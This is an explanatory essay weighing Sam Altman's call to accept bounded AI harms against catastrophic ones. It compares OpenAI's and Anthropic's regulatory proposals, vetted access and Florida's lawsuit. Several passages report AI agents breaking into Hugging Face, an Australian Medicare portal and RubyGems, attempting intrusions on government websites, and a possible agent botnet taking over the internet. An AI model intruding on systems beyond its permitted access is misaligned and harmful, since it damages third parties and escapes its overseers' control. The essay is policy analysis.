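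OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the second ability.

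Evidence on the first is less clear. In an earlier assessment, the security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" class. Getting through a company's network may be easier for these models than finding a new flaw in the best-protected products.

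The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks only capabilities that could lead to severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths. OpenAI's concern about cyber capability at this level is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems. Altman listed "major hacks" alongside scams, but by OpenAI's own account some hacks could be far worse than a bounded harm, so major hacks can fall on both sides of his line.

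He could reply that a capability isn't yet a harm. OpenAI's safeguards stand between the public and what AISI tested, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. This is a large improvement, though someone who can try repeatedly doesn't need every request to work. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in eight tries would be

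1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true odds should be lower. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

These replies give good reasons to think most hacks will stay bounded, but they don't show that all will. An attack that spread to the control systems of power stations would not stay bounded, even if a person ordered it. To be consistent, Altman would have to sort hacks by what they could reach and how far they could spread, and treat the worst as unacceptable, along with a serious loss of control.

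Altman also wanted the risks to be understood, and hacking doesn't pass that test very well either. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the older estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the newer one by a factor of 5.9. A hospital that used the older figure to plan its defences a year ahead would prepare for attackers about half as capable as the ones it would face.

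In April, Altman said that AI could make a "world-shaking" cyberattack possible within a year, and he pointed to open-source models as a likely cause, as Gülen (2026) reported. He also warned in *Vanity Fair* of a "tidal wave" of security problems from rivals' open models. That warning served the interests of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, but it could still be right.

The AISI test makes his worry more concrete. Its results with safeguards off don't describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they may describe a future open model quite well. People who download a model can sometimes remove its guardrails, and nobody can recall the copies. In July, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported an estimate that open models trail the closed frontier by three to six months. If that gap held, an open model about as good at hacking as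 GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between February and May 2027. AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025 but cautioned that open models might not reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

Perrigo also reported that OpenAI signed an open letter in July urging the US government not to ban open models. So Altman foresees a wave of attacks using such models, and his company has opposed the most direct way to prevent it. His position is coherent if he thinks a ban would fail or restrict freedom too much. But he then needs to be confident that the wave will consist of many attacks that each do limited damage. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 1,000 attempts on 1,000 networks would cost about $168,000, which a criminal group or a small state could afford. Even if no single victim suffered a catastrophe, the specialists who help organisations recover couldn't help hundreds of them in the same week.

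### Small harms that add up

Other harms might be less conspicuous than a thousand simultaneous attacks, accumulating over years without any event large enough to count as a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, security failures, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and rights violations. These reinforce one another and weaken society's resilience until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

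AI harms can become dangerous in total even when no single one is. Suppose a country's banks, courts and technical staff can repair 100 AI-related disruptions a month. If 90 occur, nothing builds up. If the number rises to 110, ten a month go unrepaired, and after a year the backlog is 120. If the backlog then takes up staff time and cuts repairs to 90 a month, it grows twice as fast. No disruption is any worse than before, so someone who checked each one separately against Altman's line would judge them all tolerable.

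*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose influence over institutions. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A state funded by oil can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and a state funded by income from AI might do the same.

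This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. A firm that kept people in charge of decisions could lose business to one that didn't. The effects would also spread from one area to another, since people with little economic weight usually have little political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence over the systems society depends on, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

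This is awkward for Altman because he defends broad access by saying that people should have "agency over the future". Gradual disempowerment would take away that agency, perhaps through the widespread use of AI that he hopes for. It could amount to a serious loss of control even if no machine ever refused an order.

The best reply is that slow harms leave time for correction. Countries phased out leaded petrol and cleaned up polluted rivers after decades of damage, once people had recognised the problem and organised against it. Benefits accumulate too, and a society with better medicine and more secure software may become more resilient on balance. Neither paper establishes how fast the harms are building up or at what point they would cause collapse, so a government that tried to prevent every small harm on these grounds would give up real benefits to avoid a danger of unknown size.

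Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, give another reason to doubt disempowerment. They expect people to remain in charge because businesses that hand decisions to poorly controlled AI will tend to suffer for it, and they predict that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, institutions will keep depending on people, though for different tasks. Broad access to AI could also help, because someone with a capable assistant is better placed to contest a decision by her bank or government.

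The reply is persuasive as long as the means of correction still work. When scams increase, newspapers can still report them and voters can still demand action. But if fabricated recordings became so common that courts could no longer rely on real ones, victims of many other harms would find it harder to get redress. Competition also weakens the prediction about supervision, because a company may keep human supervisors only until its rivals discover that they can do without theirs. Altman could account for this by judging small harms partly by whether they damage society's ability to notice and repair others. He would also have to review the total harm from time to time, because checking each harm separately would not reveal the backlog of unrepaired ones.

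## The dispute with Anthropic over access and regulation

Altman thinks people could lose their say over the future abruptly as well as gradually, if a few companies kept the best AI for themselves. He told Politico that this danger was the main reason he disagrees with people who want tighter restrictions on the technology than he does.

### The case for broad access

He had explained the worry on David Senra's podcast on 23 August, six weeks before the Politico interview appeared. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have any say in how it changes society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, but he thought this fear could itself help put control in a few hands.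 He said some people are so nervous about the risks that they conclude "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

This could happen without anyone setting out to create a monopoly. Suppose an attack by AI agents closes a country's ports for a week, and the government responds by allowing only two approved companies to run the most capable models. The ports reopen, but the rule may last for decades, because both companies profit from it and the agencies that supervise them have come to depend on their help.

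Altman's remarks are short, and some of the best support for them comes from his rival Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A company that far ahead would have a similar advantage over its customers, its competitors and perhaps its own government. Amodei cited the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state. He worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

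If he is right, it isn't enough for the people who control the technology to have good intentions. They may make mistakes, their successors may be worse, and the people they shut out may lack the means to replace them. Concentrated control would then be hard to reverse, as would a serious loss of control to AI, which helps explain why Altman rejects both.

The same essay contains an example of what Altman calls agency. Amodei proposed that anyone facing adverse action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Suppose a tax office used AI to check ten years of a café's receipts and wrongly accused the owner of fraud. She could find the error in an afternoon with a comparable system, but with a much weaker one she might have to accept the accusation without being able to check it. The proposed right would be of little use if only officials and a few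 large firms had the best models.

Exclusion also prevents benefits that are hard to predict. Altman told Senra that AI was about to produce the greatest boom in small businesses anyone had seen. Amodei likewise wants people to try AI in as many new ways as possible, because he thinks society will discover new kinds of work that way. A single lab that handed out the benefits would have to guess what a plumber or a village school might do with AI, and it would probably miss most of the good ideas.

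Altman also told Senra that society and AI models would "evolve together". He admitted that he had expected much faster disruption after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and he now thinks the change will be smoother because businesses move slowly. This supports the case for early access, since people can adapt only to systems they have encountered.

This is a good argument against a monopoly, but it doesn't show how broad access should be, and it largely equates access with control. Millions of people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps the weights, sets the terms and can close an account. A translator who has built her business on ChatGPT gets a lot of help from it but has very little power over OpenAI. She would have the model itself only if OpenAI released its weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, but SiliconANGLE noted that its most powerful models remain closed.

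Competition limits an AI company's power over its customers more than widespread access does, because customers can switch to another company. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to have several strong developers and rules that bind them all. The better reason to give many people access is that they would otherwise miss the benefits.

### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei published his essay on policy on 10 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). It proposes regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

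Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He had seen this in Anthropic's own safety policy, where he thought following a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of the effort into things that mattered little. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its legislative proposal, says the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

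The summary also specifies which models the rules would cover. If *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, *R* is the developer's AI revenue and *D* is its spending on AI research and development, the rules apply when

*C* > 10²⁵ and (*R* > $500 million or *D* > $1 billion)

A university or a small start-up would fall outside the financial thresholds. So would a company with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget, even if it trained a model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus. The thresholds protect small developers but leave this gap, which will grow if training becomes cheaper.

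The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next generation. The second was the intrusion at Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, no worse aligned than the ones in that intrusion, might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

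He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

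He said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) described for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Three cover risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast AI improves itself and moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale.

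Anthropic had also begun to wait 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones. It had postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. These delays are modest and Anthropic chose their length itself, but they make the idea of pacing less vague.

### Whether Anthropic wants one lab to hold AI

None of these texts proposes that a single lab should have the technology, and much of what they do propose would make little sense if one did. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company adopts a safety practice and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. This strategy depends on there being competitors. Under the November principles, the government's veto would also apply to a lab that kept its best model to itself. Anthropic also recommends that governments and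 companies develop safeguards together so that cyber capabilities "can be shared broadly".

Amodei and Altman seem to disagree very little about the claim that made Altman's headlines, that the world should accept some bad things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", although good choices could make them very small. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Half of Anthropic's June framework deals with resilience, including early warning of new outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and the replacement of old software in critical infrastructure.

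Altman may have had somebody else in mind. He named nobody in the quoted remarks to Senra either, and SiliconANGLE was inferring when it called them "almost certainly" a veiled reference to Amodei. Individual Anthropic employees may also hold views that the company doesn't publish. But if Altman meant to describe Anthropic's stated position, he described it incorrectly.

A few of Anthropic's positions do lean toward the concentrated control of AI that Altman fears. It had released no open-weight model by August, and in July it refused to endorse such models, as SiliconANGLE noted. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would leave the strongest AI to a group of democracies. He also concedes that the race to the top works better when Anthropic is in the lead, which gives him a reason to want more influence for his own company than for others. Someone who distrusts Anthropic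 could reasonably find that worrying, but it is far from a plan for a monopoly.

A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closer to one. The company said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The aim was to avoid a careless race, and the charter also promised to spread the benefits widely. But the strongest labs would still have merged their efforts into one. That is a plausible origin for the view that Altman said he understood but didn't share.

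Anthropic's harshest critics on safety aren't asking for AI to be left to one lab either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an example of what Altman called "the stricter AI safety people", wanted stronger rules for every developer, including Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that the standards it wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

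Dave Karpf came closer to Altman's worry about private power, but he applied it to the whole industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether AI companies should police themselves and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The company was also talking of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that the leading companies designed among themselves could preserve their lead. Amodei has accepted part of this criticism. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

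The Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the proposed rules apply only to frontier models. That is a good response to the claim that Anthropic wants to overwhelm small competitors with paperwork, but it doesn't address who may use the most capable models, because the rules would cover those models. If a regulator blocked the next version of ChatGPT, the public couldn't use it, even if many start-ups were exempt. The better reply would have been that Anthropic wants several companies to sell frontier models, provided each model passes its tests.

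### Where the companies agree

OpenAI supported slowing down before Amodei's essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), a blog post of 6 September, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman endorsed Amodei's call six days later, writing that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

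OpenAI's position on regulation changed considerably within a few weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* described its August request as "a surprising 180". OpenAI wanted SB 53, the California law on catastrophic risk, to require that models be monitored, during training or testing, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Such a rule directly targets incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

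On 9 September, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, announced the company's support for four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The bills dealt with independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also asked Congress for mandatory national rules for a handful of well-resourced labs, almost the same scope as Anthropic's proposal.

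TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that Altman thinks governments should not regulate AI at all. The remarks it quoted from the Senra interview don't support this, and OpenAI's policies contradict it.

OpenAI didn't always meet the standards it proposed. Lehane wrote that a developer should give prompt written notice when its model breaks into another organisation's protected systems. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks, and it didn't tell the Australian agency until the next day.

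### What "lighter touch" leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on so much that "lighter touch" has to refer to something fairly specific. Anthropic's June summary also says that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and adapt as models advance. The clearest difference is in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, which Lehane still recommended in September.

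The blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would do the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

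| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers do the rules cover? | A handful of well-resourced labs | Those above thresholds for computing and money |
| Must someone outside the company test a model before release? | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Yes |
| Can the government block a release? | No | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
| What about models the company uses only internally? | Outside experts assess them periodically | The government can block their training or use |
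| May states pass stricter laws on the same risks? | No, once a full federal framework exists | Yes, in most areas |
| Does following the rules protect a company from lawsuits? | No blanket protection | No |

Suppose evaluators find that a new model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a virus, and that its safeguards fail one time in twenty. Anthropic's proposal would allow the government to stop the release. OpenAI's would require the developer to publish the finding, with sensitive details removed, but the developer could then release the model if it considered the remaining risk well managed.

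OpenAI or Anthropic might well hold such a model back without being ordered to, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra for a lesser reason. A veto matters most for a developer with worse judgement or less money. Amodei made this point in November when he wrote that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. It is difficult to see why the company that profits from the release should make the final decision about catastrophic risks that Altman says the world should not accept.

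Altman's worry about concentrated power is one answer. A government that can block any frontier model can also punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Amodei would limit the veto to a few named risks and require a well-defined administrative process. That should help, though officials can still misuse it.

Delay is another drawback. Amodei himself complained that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a treatment, and that AI could overwhelm them with new ones. OpenAI would set a deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if CAISI hadn't finished evaluating it. Suppose an evaluation takes three weeks, CAISI has two teams, and ten models arrive at the start of a 13-week quarter. The teams can finish eight. If the deadlines fall at the end of the quarter, the other two models could be released without a full evaluation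 under OpenAI's rule, but would have to wait under a strict version of the FAA's.

Neither default is good, and the obvious remedy is to hire a third team. OpenAI's rule would let the most dangerous model of the year through if it arrived late in the queue. A better compromise would let models that passed a quick first screening go ahead at the deadline and hold back only those that looked dangerous.

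The blueprint also depends on institutions that don't fully exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had listed obligations that must be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. Anthropic's plan has much the same difficulty, because the veto it proposes would depend on the quality of the tests behind it.

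The other large disagreement is over state laws. OpenAI wants a complete federal framework to replace state rules on the same frontier risks, so that companies face a single standard. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be a floor and leave states free to go further, a passage Mowshowitz quoted and agreed with. OpenAI's version would be simpler for companies to follow, but Amodei's would be safer if Congress passed a weak law and didn't update it for ten years.

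### Between open release and a single holder

Developers and governments have many options between public access and one lab that doles out the benefits, the two that Altman contrasted. The most open option is to publish a model's weights. The next most open is to sell the model through an online service, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do, which lets the developer refuse requests and watch for abuse.

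In a staged release, the developer might give a new model to software companies and hospitals in March, to businesses in May and to everyone in July, stopping if something goes wrong. This order would make use of the "defenders window", Greg Brockman's term, cited by Lehane, for a limited period in which frontier AI can strengthen critical systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. Altman's objection to exclusion is much weaker against a staged release, because it only delays the public's benefits.

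Vetted access reserves some abilities for people who can show they need them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. A novelist and a bank's security team can therefore use the same underlying model, but only the security team can get its full help with breaking into a test network.

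Screening applicants inevitably involves errors. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 100 of them are fronts for criminals, and the screening rejects 95% of the fronts and 10% of the honest applicants. Five fronts get in, and 990 honest organisations are turned away:

100 × 0.05 = 5 and 9,900 × 0.10 = 990

How strict the screening should be depends on how much harm a front could do. Rejecting 990 honest applicants would seem excessive if the worst a front could do was run a few scams, but admitting five fronts would be too many if one could shut down a power grid. Altman's own distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks is therefore a reason to vet access to some abilities.

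OpenAI also restricts access. It applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky, and its blueprint describes a Cyber Action Plan under which AI helps "trusted defenders" find threats earlier, which requires someone to decide which defenders to trust. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so for a time only one lab in San Francisco had it. The two companies' practices are closer than Altman's contrast suggests, since both sell capable models to the public, hold back others and make most of these decisions themselves.

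Licensing would give the decision to a public authority. In aviation, a manufacturer needs the FAA's certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, but several manufacturers hold certificates and millions of people fly. Amodei's proposal is close to this, although a power to block a release is a little weaker than a rule requiring the regulator's approval before every release. Compliance costs could drive out smaller developers and leave the field to a few large ones, so the exemption for companies below the thresholds matters.

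Under liability, a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to compensate the people it harmed, and the prospect of paying would make it more careful beforehand. This suits the harms on the tolerable side of Altman's line, because it leaves the public free to use AI and makes a negligent developer pay for some of the damage. It works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $300 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger at $300 billion than at $20 billion. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agreed that liability isn't enough on its own.

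A government could combine several of these measures. For example, it could leave ordinary chatbots to the market and the courts, require staged releases for models with new hacking capabilities, and limit detailed help with dangerous viruses to vetted users. This policy would preserve nearly everything Altman defended in the interview. It would also require officials or companies to withhold some capabilities from most people, and Altman has good reason to want them to do that sparingly and in public.

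### The November exchange over handing decisions to AI

The argument about agency then turned to whether people should give decision-making power to AI itself. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Without naming Anthropic, Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had both spoken in favor of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

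Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Both accounts can be true, because a chief executive may reject a view that some of his staff hold. His distinction is also sensible. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions many times an hour, but the passenger still chooses the destination and the legislature sets the speed limit. His published proposals would give governments more power over AI developers, which fits the denial better than the accusation.

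The distinction gets harder to apply as the tasks grow. A city council might let an AI system time the traffic lights, then plan the bus routes, then draft a transport budget that the councillors approve every year without changes. Each of these is a task, but by the end the councillors may be governing in name only. Democratic control would depend on whether they could still understand the budget well enough to reject it, and whether anyone in the city could write a different one.

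## Who may accept the risk and who checks the line

When Altman advised the world to accept some bad things from AI, he headed a company that would profit if the world agreed. Several critics asked why he should decide, and who would bear the harm he was willing to tolerate. They did not address where tolerable harm ends and catastrophe begins.

### Whether the public has agreed

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said "no dice" to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" decide for everyone else, Sunil reported. DeSantis is a Republican, but Turner (2026), in *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept ‘some bad things’*, contrasted his worries about AI with President Trump's position.

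People can reject Altman's advice about what the world "should" accept, so he could answer that he hadn't decided anything. But they can't reject a product launch in the same way. Once a company sells a model that can clone voices, a scammer may call a woman using her grandson's voice whether or not she agrees with Altman.

A better answer is that no company could ask everyone. Suppose each person whom a new product might harm would agree to the risk with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that 1,000 such people would all agree is

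0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of consenting to a risk, the chance that 10,000 people all consent is about one in 22,000. Requiring everybody's consent would have kept cars, aeroplanes and gas heating off the market, so it can't be the right rule for AI either.

Societies usually deal with this by deciding together. Pedestrians never agreed one by one to share the streets with cars, but their representatives set speed limits, made drivers carry insurance and can lower the limits after a bad year. AI has much less of this. Congress hasn't passed a law on it, and California's law on frontier models deals mainly with catastrophic risk, so it hardly amounts to public agreement to put up with scams and hacks.

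Using ChatGPT suggests that a person accepts the risk to herself, but she can't accept it for her neighbour, and asking for a recipe doesn't express a view on how OpenAI should train its next model. In mid-September a Politico poll found that nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a post that the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) thought an alarmist story was winning. The poll doesn't show what people would accept in return for AI's benefits, but it makes it hard to believe that the public has silently agreed to the risk.

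Consent gives Altman another reason to treat catastrophes differently. People who agree to a bounded harm can change their minds. If fraud gets worse than they expected, they can elect someone who will restrict voice cloning. After an irreversible loss of control, they couldn't correct their decision, and some of them might be dead. Even a large majority therefore has less authority to accept that kind of risk for everyone else.

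DeSantis's objection also resembles one of Altman's own. Altman thought it unacceptable for a single lab to keep AI and share out the benefits, because people would lose their agency over the future. If people should have that agency, they should presumably also have some say in which risks they run. OpenAI's support for state laws and mandatory federal rules is more consistent with this than anything Altman said in the interview. But Australians, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into, can't give their consent through American laws.

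### Florida's request to the court

Six days before the interview appeared, Florida asked a judge to take part of the decision away from OpenAI. The request is part of a lawsuit that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed against the company and Altman in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Office of the Attorney General, accused them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

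The suit relies mostly on ordinary consumer law. According to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), Florida says OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, was grossly negligent and created a public nuisance. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. It is now in Florida's 10th Judicial Circuit, the court that Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* named in June.

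On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continued. A plaintiff who wants one generally has to persuade the judge that it is likely to win in the end and that waiting would do harm which money couldn't repair later. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, listed what Florida wants the court to order. OpenAI would have to:

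- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The state also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I".

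The first request bears most directly on Altman's line, and reporters described it slightly differently. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* referred to "third-party guardrails", while Sunil wrote that third parties would have to approve the guardrails. Approval seems more practical, because an outside engineer can judge whether a company's monitoring works but would struggle to build it without knowing the company's systems as well as its staff do. Either way, OpenAI could not continue development until an outside party was satisfied.

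Florida's lawyers argued in their motion that OpenAI had practically requested such an order, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Uthmeier added in a video that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

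OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable distinction. Suppose two rival developers each earn $10 billion a year. If both slow down, each earns $9 billion, but if only one does, it earns $4 billion and its rival $14 billion. Either company could sincerely support a law that slowed both and still oppose an order that slowed it alone. Altman's failure to join Florida's motion is therefore weak evidence that his call for a slowdown was insincere. However, OpenAI has shown that it can slow down alone, since it paused some of its training in August.

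As evidence, the state cited attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and RubyGems, a service for programmers, and attempts to break into US government websites. Its motion also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, when the public knew of only dozens. According to Walker and Lotz, the incidents varied in severity, and most of those investigated so far weren't known to have caused real-world harm. Many may have been trivial, but voters and judges can hardly decide how much misbehaviour to accept if they learn about most of it months later from a news site.

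The request to halt new models looks harder to win than the others. If a company misleads parents about its chatbot, a judge can order it to correct the advertisement or check users' ages. Training a model in another state is less closely connected to misleading parents, and an order to halt it would affect people far outside Florida. A person in Ohio could complain that one judge in Highlands County was deciding for her, much as DeSantis complained about the oligarchs. But the judge would at least hear both sides and give reasons, and OpenAI could appeal.

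The motion was still pending when Altman's interview appeared, so the case had tested Florida's theory but had not yet given the state any power over OpenAI's models.

### Who gains and who pays

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud". Sunil quoted him as saying that Altman was in effect telling the public to "suck it up" so that it could make AI companies rich and powerful.

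Altman didn't say that. He defended the bargain by pointing to what other people would get from it, and his own profit doesn't make the argument wrong. Still, Marcus had identified a real problem, which would exist whatever Altman's motives were. The company decides whether to release a model, but much of the harm falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

Suppose a release would earn a company *G*, give its users benefits worth *U* beyond what they pay, and do harm worth *H* to others. The company has to pay for a share *s* of that harm. The release is worthwhile overall if

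*G* + *U* > *H*

but it is profitable for the company if

*G* > *sH*

These conditions can disagree in both directions, as two invented releases show (in millions of dollars, with *s* at 10%).

| | Company's gain | Users' gain | Harm to others | Worthwhile overall? | Profitable for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voice-cloning tool | 100 | 200 | 500 | No, 300 is less than 500 | Yes, 100 is more than 50 |
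| A free medical adviser | 20 | 500 | 300 | Yes, 520 is more than 300 | No, 20 is less than 30 |

Marcus worries about cases like the voice-cloning tool, which the company would release even though other people would bear most of the harm. The medical adviser example supports Altman's position, because users would get nearly all of the benefit. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, the company would correctly withhold the voice-cloning tool, but it would have even less reason to offer the medical adviser.

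Even when a release is worthwhile overall, the people it harms are still worse off, and good medical advice given to strangers doesn't make up for their losses. One remedy is a fund through which those who gain compensate those who lose. If AI companies earned $50 billion a year from American customers, a 1.8% levy would cover the $893 million in AI-linked losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. Covering the Consumer Federation of America's much higher estimate of $6.3 billion would take a levy of about 13%. It would be hard to establish whether a scammer had really used AI, and the fund would need some defence against false claims, but a company that offered to pay into it would have a good answer to Marcus.

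Altman's promise to reject catastrophic risk doesn't help much here, because Marcus isn't very afraid of catastrophe. In his September post, Marcus expected criminals to use AI to attack poorly protected infrastructure and cheat people out of a lot of money, which are harms that Altman would tolerate. He doubted that AI would ever attack humans on its own, which is the harm that Altman would refuse.

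### Whether Altman's opinions deserve the attention

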